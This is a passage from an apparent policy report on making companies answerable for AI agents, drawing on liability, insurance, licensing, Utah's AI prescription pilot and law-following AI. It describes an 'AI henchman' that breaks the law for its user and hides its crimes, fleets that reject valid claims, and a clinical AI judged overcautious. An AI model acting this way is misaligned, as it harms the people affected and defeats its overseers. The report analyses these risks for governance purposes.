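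Policies must also define what counts as one claim. Suppose a policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, both per claim, and no overall cap that affects the payout. If the 200 failed caseloads count as 200 claims, the insurer pays $75,000 for each, or $15 million in total. If they count as one claim because they share a cause, it pays $1 million. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest that AI policies state in advance whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

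### Moral hazard when failures are rare

Insured companies may take less care because someone else pays for their mistakes, which economists call moral hazard. If a company has full cover at a fixed premium, the $30,000 tests save it nothing, even if they would prevent $200,000 of expected harm.

A deductible can restore the incentive when losses are frequent. If a flaw harms two caseloads in an average year, any deductible above $15,000 per claim makes the tests worthwhile. But if the flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing a single $20 million claim, the deductible would have to exceed $3 million. A small contractor couldn't pay that, and a company that could might see little reason to buy insurance.

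Basing the price on past losses has the same weakness. A department of human handlers with twice the normal error rate would have about four losses a year instead of two, and the carrier would probably notice within a few years. A fleet with a 1% annual risk of total failure has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a fleet with a 2% risk has an 82% chance. After ten years, the carrier could hardly tell the two fleets apart, and both would have changed models several times.

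Trout and colleagues therefore want carriers to base prices partly on tests of the current system. Performance evaluations estimate how often it fails in normal use, while red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, gives some idea of how bad a failure could be. The carrier would multiply the likely cost of an error by its frequency and the amount of use, then adjust for the fleet's design, the industry and the risk that many customers fail together. In the table above, that last adjustment would multiply the expected loss by about 1.24 if each fleet had its own flaw and by about 8.9 if the fleets shared one.

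Testing is the tool best suited to a fleet, because an auditor can run the agents on 10,000 old claims before they handle any new ones. But the auditor will find only the flaws that those claims expose. If none of the old claims involved a flood that began as a burst pipe, the agents could pass the test and still misread the clause that covers it.

### Exclusions and new policies

Most insurance that covers AI agents currently provides little of this discipline, because it covers them unintentionally. Policies written before companies used agents often don't mention AI, so they may pay for its mistakes. This is known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of carriers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. If a carrier has never asked how a company manages its fleet, it can't charge less for careful management.

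Carriers have begun to exclude AI instead. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that drafts the standard wording many US carriers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. The definition of generative AI in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", which would include AI agents. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that carriers worry AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims.

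These exclusions would have little effect on the invented insurer, because wrongly rejecting a claim usually causes none of the listed injuries. They would matter more to a US company whose AI made false statements about a business, as Google's did in Munich.

The "absolute" AI exclusion from the carrier W. R. Berkley is a bigger threat to the insurer. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it is for E&O insurance and policies that protect directors and fiduciaries. It excludes the use or development of AI and extends to the policyholder's own procedures for using it. If the insurer's E&O policy contained this exclusion, the insurer would probably have no cover for the fleet's mistakes.

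*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AI exclusion filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others. US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues, but a carrier with an approved form doesn't have to use it. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many carriers were adopting them. The insurance broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that one of them, CG 40 47, is beginning to appear on policies.

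Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are generally clarifying how existing policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. Some are discussing exclusions for a single model failure that affects many companies, or for an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision.

An exclusion applies to careful and careless companies alike. It removes the moral hazard, since an uninsured company pays for its own mistakes, but if the company is a contractor with $1 million in assets, its victims lose their best chance of being paid.

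A few companies sell policies written specifically for AI. Armilla launched one in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, tied to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's prices would depend on how safe the agent is.

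To get an AIUC-1 certificate, a company must have specified safeguards and pass tests that auditors repeat every quarter. For invented facts, the safeguards include filters that check whether a source supports an answer. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, whereas the international standard ISO 42001 is likely to change about every five years and doesn't mention invented facts. But AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so an insurer would learn little from the certificate about its most expensive risk, a flaw shared by the fleets of competing companies.

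AIUC has several interests in this system's success. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a blog post from a security vendor, points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the policies. It earns commission on the premiums, while a licensed carrier pays the claims. Trout and colleagues argue that insurance improves auditing because carriers lose money when an audit misses something. That argument applies more to the carrier than to AIUC. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which they disclose.

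Neither Armilla nor AIUC appears to publish its prices, and there seems to be no public record of a claim paid under a policy written for AI agents. Trout and colleagues call the current products expensive and often narrow. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers a single model failure affecting many policyholders. They classified products mostly by what carriers say in public, which may be more generous than the contracts. It is therefore too early to know whether these policies make anyone more careful.

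### Whether insurers work as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can do much of what regulators do, and sometimes do it better, because they collect information about losses and make money by preventing them. An insurer can set a safety standard, check that customers follow it and change the price when they don't. On this view, insurance can reduce the moral hazard it creates.

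Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do much less to make their customers safer than theory predicts. Research on safety is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. An insurer can often make a profit by charging for the average risk without persuading anyone to reduce it. Safer customers also need less insurance in the long run.

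Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have since made a similar argument about AI. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurance tends to reduce harm where companies already had too little reason to be careful. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but has no financial reason to count that benefit, while an insurer that covers the whole street does. The equivalent for AI would be a carrier that covers 100 fleets on one model and pays to test that model once. A company running one of those fleets would pay for tests that protect itself, but only the carrier would gain from protecting all of them.

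Both sides can draw on the historical evidence. Rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s eventually led insurers and American anaesthesiologists to study closed claims and find out what was killing patients. Insurers later offered discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted the resulting practices, and deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and drugs probably account for some of that fall. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. But insurers prefer customers with good security, so the insured businesses may have been safer anyway.

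Cyber insurance also provides some of the best evidence for the sceptics. After some attacks, Trout says, insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces what the cyber insurer pays but makes another attack more likely to succeed. A carrier that covers an insurer's claims fleet could likewise advise the insurer to delete its logs early.

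There are also signs that carriers aren't looking very closely at AI. In one survey, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

How much liability insurance disciplines the invented insurer depends largely on how often its victims collect. If the insurer pays for only one loss in ten, its carrier has no more reason than it does to want the $30,000 tests. A liability carrier can make a company respond to the liability it faces, but not to losses that nobody will make it pay for. The optimists' case is strongest when victims usually collect and carriers can test the fleet, and neither condition holds reliably yet.

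### Compulsory cover

The companies that most need this discipline may not buy insurance. The contractor with $1 million in assets expects to lose only $10,000 a year from a failure, so it won't pay a six-figure premium to protect other people.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, as for drivers, and strict liability for some AI harms. Suppose the law required the contractor to have $20 million of cover, and a carrier with 100 independent customers charged it $248,000. If the carrier reduced the premium substantially for contractors that bought the $30,000 tests, the contractor would buy them.

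If the carrier charged every contractor the same premium, the tests would save them no money. Compulsory cover would still help in one way, because a contractor whose fleet earned less than the premium would have to close it. Trout makes this argument about insurance for AI developers, saying that even crude prices discourage excessive activity if they rise with the amount of AI a company uses.

A law requiring insurance would need a high enough minimum, since $1 million of cover would leave most of a $20 million failure uninsured. It would also have to prohibit policies that exclude failures of the underlying model, or a contractor could comply and still have no cover for the event most likely to bankrupt it. But without that exclusion, some carriers might stop selling the cover, and if none sold it, contractors could not operate legally.

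For catastrophic risks, Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that AI developers would own together. If the developers didn't form one, the government could require them to have insurance and require insurers to provide it through a joint company. The model is American nuclear power, where ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. Members of a mutual have a reason to inspect one another because each pays for the others' accidents. Such inspection works for a few nuclear operators or AI developers, but it would be much harder for thousands of companies that run claims fleets.

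A government could instead set up a fund that pays victims without deciding who was responsible, one of the options Haykel describes. The family with the burnt house would get its money sooner. But if every company paid the same levy, a contractor that tested its agents would pay as much as one that didn't.

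## Licensing the agent, its makers or a named human

Liability and insurance are much weaker incentives when victims seldom collect, but a professional licence depends less on payouts. In the earlier example, the invented insurer's handlers were careful because they could lose a licence worth $5,000. Once AI agents replace the handlers, a regulator could license the agents or the engineers who build them, or require a named human to answer for what the agents do.

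### What a licence consists of

A state that licenses claims adjusters typically tests them before they start and limits them to certain kinds of claim. It also sets standards of conduct that an employer can't waive, hears complaints, and can suspend or revoke the licence. Some of these measures are easier to apply to software than others.

| Part of the licence | Claims adjuster | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
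| Entry test | Passes an exam, usually once | Can take a much longer test, but a new model or new instructions may make the result out of date |
| Limited scope | Must decline other kinds of claim | Software can block other kinds of claim |
| Duty of care | Owes it personally | A person or company has to owe it instead |
| Complaints | Go on one person's record | Can go on one record for every copy |
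| Suspension | Stops the work and costs the adjuster income | Stops the work but costs the agent nothing |

Since suspension costs the agent nothing, any deterrence has to come from the money that its vendor or deployer loses.

### Licensing clinical AI as a practitioner

The most developed proposal for licensing AI comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue that regulating AI as a device doesn't suit generative AI, which can do many tasks. They ask whether regulators should license it somewhat as they license doctors.

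Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a plan for licensing medical AI. An AI system would pass "AI national board examinations" and then a supervised "residency" at accredited centres. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could restrict the system further or switch it off. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a digital licensing board would hear complaints. The board could put the system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence, and would publish its actions.

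The plan also assigns the duty of care. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for riskier work under a restricted licence, and the developer would become liable as the system gained independence. This would give patients someone to sue, but for the most independent systems a company would bear the penalty, as it does under enterprise liability.

Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed licensing, especially for systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks unsupervised. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery*, by contrast, argues that licensing products to practise independently "should be avoided". It recommends voluntary approval routes designed for software, with liability for whoever can best reduce the risk. But if a company never sought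 voluntary approval, a regulator would have no approval to suspend.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has come closest to trying this. A state office can waive rules for companies that want to test AI, and in October 2025 it signed a contract with Doctronic, a health technology company. Since January 2026, Doctronic's chatbot has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. It asks patients about side effects and other medicines, and refers difficult cases to a doctor. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

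Eric Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state disagrees, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that an agreement does not license AI companies to practise a profession. It adds that a waiver or the whole pilot can end at any time.

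The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* reduces doctors' supervision in three phases, like a medical residency. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. They review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs before that group can move to the second phase.

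Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Doctors also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it referred to them.

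At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. In the third phase, reviewing a 10% sample would catch about two of them, after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions. The other 20 might not harm anyone, because a doctor who wants more information may find nothing wrong. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. The state also had no robust evidence yet that the pilot benefited patients.

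These are early results from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has ordered an independent review. The American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Two doctors can agree on a renewal because neither knows the patient has a new stomach ulcer. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, doctors won't have tested the tuned system, so it should probably repeat the first phase.

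The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and noted that the board is only advisory. The two sides have since set up a working group, and the state has removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

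A doctor's name appears on every AI renewal. The licensing standards for the clinicians responsible are "untouched", as the state's FAQ says, but the contract limits their enforcement. In it, the state promises not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, so long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. As worded, a doctor who phones a patient to check a worrying answer could lose this protection, while one who never looks at the case keeps it.

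Patients keep their right to sue, and Utah requires AI companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told the public radio programme Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether the company is responsible in the way a doctor who signs a prescription would be (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

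In October, Utah approved three more clinical pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI. Many follow the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), which would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. The institute wants to stop doctors from using the rules to protect their jobs, something licensed professions have done. But the supermajority requirement would also make it harder to narrow an AI system's licence after the system had hurt someone.

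### Garfield AI and the licensed firm

England and Wales took a more conventional route, licensing the firm rather than the AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide legal services purely through AI. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court by drafting letters and court documents and guiding the client through the claim. According to The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law*, the AI doesn't propose case law, because the risk of invented cases is too high.

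Garfield has reported more than 600 claims started on its platform in a little over a year, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. It has also won a trial at Wandsworth County Court, where a freelance consultant recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees and the judge dismissed a counterclaim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. One win is little evidence of how often the system makes mistakes.

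The firm had four solicitors and a barrister in a team of about 15 when the SRA authorised it, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. With 600 claims a year, each solicitor would be responsible for about three new claims a week, few enough to read properly. The arrangement will become much harder to judge if the same four answer for 60,000 claims.

### What suspension means when one model does all the work

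Police can ticket a human driver for running a red light, and a driver who gets enough tickets can lose their licence. When officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to ticket, although a regulator can suspend a whole fleet of driverless cars.

California's Assembly Bill 1777 fills part of this gap. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The notice carries no fine and resembles a complaint on a professional's record. Its effect depends on whether the DMV restricts the fleet or suspends the company's permit after a series of notices.

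The DMV had already used both penalties against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there, and Cruise complied. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, giving as one reason that the company had misrepresented the technology's safety. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

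The suspension hurt Cruise, but people in San Francisco could take a taxi or a Waymo instead. A family with an open insurance claim can't take it to another insurer. Suppose the fleet handles 100,000 claims a year and a regulator suspends it for 30 days. That delays about 8,200 claims, and if each delay costs the claimant $100, the suspension does about $820,000 of harm. The fleet's errors cost only $200,000 a year, so the regulator would be reluctant to suspend it, and the insurer would know this.

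A narrower suspension is more believable. If the agents misread scanned documents, and 5% of claims contain one, the regulator could take only those claims away from the fleet, about 410 a month. Under the old system, each of the 200 handlers dealt with about 42 claims a month, so ten people could do the work without delay. But the insurer would have to keep ten trained people available, and a company that has just replaced its whole department may not have done so.

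Utah uses a similar fallback in its newer pilots, where AI may diagnose and treat a few conditions. After a severe adverse event, the company must pause the AI's independent work and return every case to human review. This works while the companies still employ enough doctors. Oskowitz hopes AI will eventually let each doctor manage thousands more patients, and there may then be too few doctors to take the work back.

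The regulator also has to decide what a suspension applies to. Unlike a doctor who loses a licence, a vendor whose model is suspended can release a new version under a new name, so the disciplinary record would have to follow the vendor from version to version. The record would also need to distinguish the vendor's mistakes from the deployer's. Otherwise, if one insurer gave its agents bad instructions, every other customer could lose its agents.

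### Licensing the makers

A regulator that can't threaten the agent could threaten the people who build it. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes requiring engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards for different uses and discipline its own members. Sharma argues that engineers currently build what profit-seeking companies tell them to, and that a licence would give them a duty to the public and some power to resist.

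Licensing engineers could restore a check that the insurer lost when agents replaced its claims handlers. If an executive told an engineer to make the fleet reject every tenth valid claim, the engineer could refuse and cite the risk to their licence. The executive could look for another engineer, but every licensed engineer would face the same penalty for complying.

Other branches of engineering already deal with products that have many contributors. A licensed engineer seals the plans for a building and answers for them, even if others drew most of the details. After two walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. The state's courts rejected the argument that the steel fabricator was responsible for the connection that failed, because the engineer who sealed the plans could not delegate that responsibility.

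An equivalent seal for AI would need standards for the engineer to certify against, and AI engineers have far fewer of them than structural engineers do. A structural engineer can calculate whether a steel rod will hold a walkway, but nobody can calculate whether a model will misread an unusual policy clause. A seal that meant only that the engineer had run certain tests might still be useful, but it would provide much less assurance.

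Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers whether AI work should be held to a malpractice standard. Under this standard, courts usually judge professionals by the customary practices of their profession, not by what a jury thinks is reasonable. Choi thinks it could eventually suit parts of AI work that require judgment and on which experts disagree, but for now favours strict liability because society doesn't yet depend on AI work as it does on medicine. The malpractice standard can be more lenient than ordinary negligence, since an engineer who followed one accepted practice may have a defence even if another would have prevented the harm.

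Earlier attempts to license software engineers attracted little interest. A US software engineering exam introduced in 2013 had only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, and its organiser then discontinued it. Most US engineers work without a licence because states commonly exempt engineers employed by manufacturers. A compulsory AI licence would require removing that exemption, and companies could respond by moving the work abroad.

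Licensing the vendor's engineers would also miss many of the choices that matter at the insurer. The insurer's own staff chose the $50,000 payment limit and the instruction to close files quickly, and the vendor's engineers may never see either. A licence would therefore also have to cover whoever approves the fleet's instructions and permissions.

### Keeping a senior manager answerable

British financial regulation already holds named managers accountable for what happens in their area. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators found it difficult to penalise executives who said they hadn't known what their banks were doing. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and insurers since 2018, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they have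 to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The case of TSB, a British bank, closely resembles that of a company buying agents from a vendor. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform run by a sister company, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that Abarca had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Abarca had not personally caused the technical faults and had left the bank before the fine.

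A penalty that follows people to their next job could deter the manager who cancelled the fleet's $30,000 tests to earn a $15,000 bonus. If a ban would cost the manager $2 million in future pay, and cancelling the tests raised the chance of a ban by one percentage point, the expected penalty would be $20,000, more than the bonus. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also prohibits firms from paying the fines it imposes on their employees, so the insurer could not cover the cost as US cities do for police officers.

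The British rules also require firms to certify every year that some less senior staff are fit for their jobs, including people who approve or monitor trading algorithms. The FCA could add people who approve a claims fleet's instructions to this group without creating a new kind of regulation.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as reasonable steps when software acts by itself. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, which covers AI agents and the accountability of senior managers. The same month, a parliamentary committee urged the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on what managers must do to avoid blame for harm caused by AI. Without such guidance, a manager might avoid useful agents, or buy a consultant's report without knowing whether it is enough.

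### Lawyers who sign what an AI wrote

It is clearer who is responsible when US lawyers use AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that lawyers who use generative AI must understand its limits and check its output as carefully as the task requires. Managers at law firms must set policies for its use, and supervisors must make sure staff follow them. The opinion is not binding, but it applies professional rules that most states have adopted in some form, and courts can penalise lawyers without relying on it.

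In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief with fictitious cases from ChatGPT and then standing by them. By spring 2026, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin contained more than 1,000 court decisions involving AI-invented material. Many concern people who represented themselves and had no law licence that could be revoked.

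Some judges have concluded that small fines don't work. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm. One had used ChatGPT, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking the citations.

The growing count doesn't prove that the penalties fail. Lawyers' use of AI has grown too, and nobody knows how many lawyers check their citations because of these cases. The penalties are at least fair, since a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes and courts expected lawyers to do so long before AI.

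### Blame without control

Penalising someone is less fair when they could not realistically have prevented the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can take the blame for failures in automated systems they barely controlled. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which much of the blame went to operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

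An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. US accident investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and found that the car had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but repeatedly misclassified her. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez was careless, but Uber had relied on one person to watch a car that usually needed no help, a task people do badly.

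Health insurance provides a closer comparison with the invented insurer. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months using a matching algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a way to speed up routine decisions. The doctors who signed the rejections were licensed, but they could not have read a patient's medical file in 1.2 seconds.

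Reviewers with more time still tend to trust the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists assessed about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced assessed only about 20% correctly when the suggestion was wrong. A licensed professional's second opinion is worth much less if they see the AI's answer first.

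People who supervise software agents also approve most of what they see. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, but approving so many makes the bad ones easier to miss. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another 2026 Anthropic study, found that new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably stopped approving every step and instead watched for trouble.

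That approach lets one person oversee more agents, provided the agents request help when they need it. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. The assistants respond to cars that request advice and don't watch every car continuously. A road closure that a robotaxi can't get past is an obvious trigger for a request, but there is no obvious trigger when a claims agent misreads a clause with high confidence.

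Utah's waiver avoids making the named doctor a moral crumple zone, but only by removing the threat of discipline altogether. A better rule would tie the penalty to what the doctor could have done. The same applies to the insurer. If one licensed adjuster had to approve all 100,000 decisions in a 1,600-hour working year, each decision would get just under a minute. If the fleet rejected 10,000 claims and the adjuster reviewed only those, each claim would get almost ten minutes, which might be enough for a simple file.

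To check whether the adjuster uses that time, the insurer could mix in old claims that the fleet is known to have rejected wrongly, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. A regulator could then penalise an adjuster who missed far more of them than colleagues with the same workload. But the adjuster would also need the power to stop the fleet, and a licence worth $5,000 may not be enough to make someone use that power when doing so would cost their employer hundreds of thousands of dollars.

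## Duties and penalties placed on the agent itself

Some legal scholars want the law to apply to AI agents as well as to the people around them. One proposal would make agents refuse unlawful orders, as a human handler could refuse them. Another would give agents money and computing power that a court could take away.

### Building refusal into the agent

The invented insurer's executive once needed most of 200 handlers to follow an order to reject every tenth valid claim. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to build agents that refuse such orders. A law-following agent would obey the company that uses it, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so would benefit its user overall.

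An AI henchman, meaning an agent willing to break the law for its user, wouldn't be reckless. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws. Unlike a human accomplice, it would have no selfish reason to testify against its user for a lighter sentence, and the user could erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

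Market pressure won't necessarily favour agents that refuse to break the law. An insurer that wrongly rejects claims, and has to pay for only a few of those rejections, profits from the rest. It would lose that profit if it used a fleet that followed the law, so a vendor selling such a fleet may lose business to one whose agents are less strict.

Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this assumption is out of date because language models can read statutes and court decisions. In results they cite from LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, GPT-4 applied rules correctly about 82% of the time but recalled them correctly only 59% of the time. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and an agent that can look up a statute doesn't have to recall it.

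O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should check that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, rather than requiring agents to obey every law, and would perhaps let agents take some legal risks. They think the case for requiring law-following agents is strongest in government work, and are unsure when private companies should have to use them.

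A fleet of insurance claims agents could easily recognize that forging an inspector's report is fraud, and should refuse to do it. An instruction to read an exclusion clause strictly is harder to judge, because it might be lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having the agent predict what a court would decide. Suppose the agent estimates a 60% chance that a court would make the insurer pay. If it refuses to reject any claim that the insurer would probably lose, the insurer can't take a genuine dispute to court. If it refuses only when it is 95% sure the insurer would lose, an executive can get away with many bad rejections by relying on unclear clauses.

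O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the research agenda. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without claiming a consensus.

### Legal duties for something that isn't a person

The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) compares telling AI agents to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, since no law applies to either. O'Keefe proposes making AI agents "legal actors", so that the law would treat their acts as their own and give them duties, but not necessarily any rights. The reverse is already common, as with babies, who have rights but almost no duties.

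Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds this idea legally workable and compares it with a Spanish category of entities that lack full legal personality. The comparison supports the view that duties don't require personhood, but the Spanish entities are run by people who can carry out the duties for them.

A simpler approach would be to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe calls this the "fictive" approach and thinks it will work less well as agents become less like people. A court would struggle to say what a human should have done while dealing with hundreds of customers at once, or after erasing their own memory. The approach also wouldn't work for a law written only for AI agents, because no human could break it.

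O'Keefe also argues that legal duties on agents would supply the tort that vicarious liability requires. If claims agents owed claimants a duty of care, the family with the burnt house could say that the agent breached it and the insurer must pay. That could matter more to the family than any effect on the agent's behaviour.

Courts would still have to extend the doctrine beyond human employees. A legislature could get the family the same money in one step by making companies liable for what their agents do, as Lior proposes. Giving agents duties of their own is therefore one way to restore the insurer's liability, but it isn't necessary.

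Many duties also depend on intent or knowledge. Like Gervais and Nay, O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts attribute intent or knowledge to an AI agent, using evidence that might eventually include its internal workings. They also suggest ignoring mental state for some purposes. An agent would then comply with a law against obtaining property by deception if it never made a false statement to obtain property, whatever it intended. This approach is more useful for testing an agent than for punishing anyone. For example, a developer can count the false statements in 10,000 trial letters without deciding whether software can intend to deceive.

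### Who would enforce the duties

The penalties would fall on people and companies. O'Keefe and colleagues consider imposing duties on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent. A court might treat the use of a henchman as negligent in itself, so a victim wouldn't have to identify a specific precaution the company failed to take. Legislators could also let victims recover purely financial losses when an agent acts unlawfully. This would help the family, because product liability usually doesn't cover their loss.

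They doubt that lawsuits would be enough where the stakes are high. Victims may not detect the unlawful act or be able to prove what caused their loss, some companies can't pay damages, and legal immunities protect governments and officials. They would therefore require the government's AI agents to pass a test before use. They are less certain about private companies, and mention a milder rule requiring developers to disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

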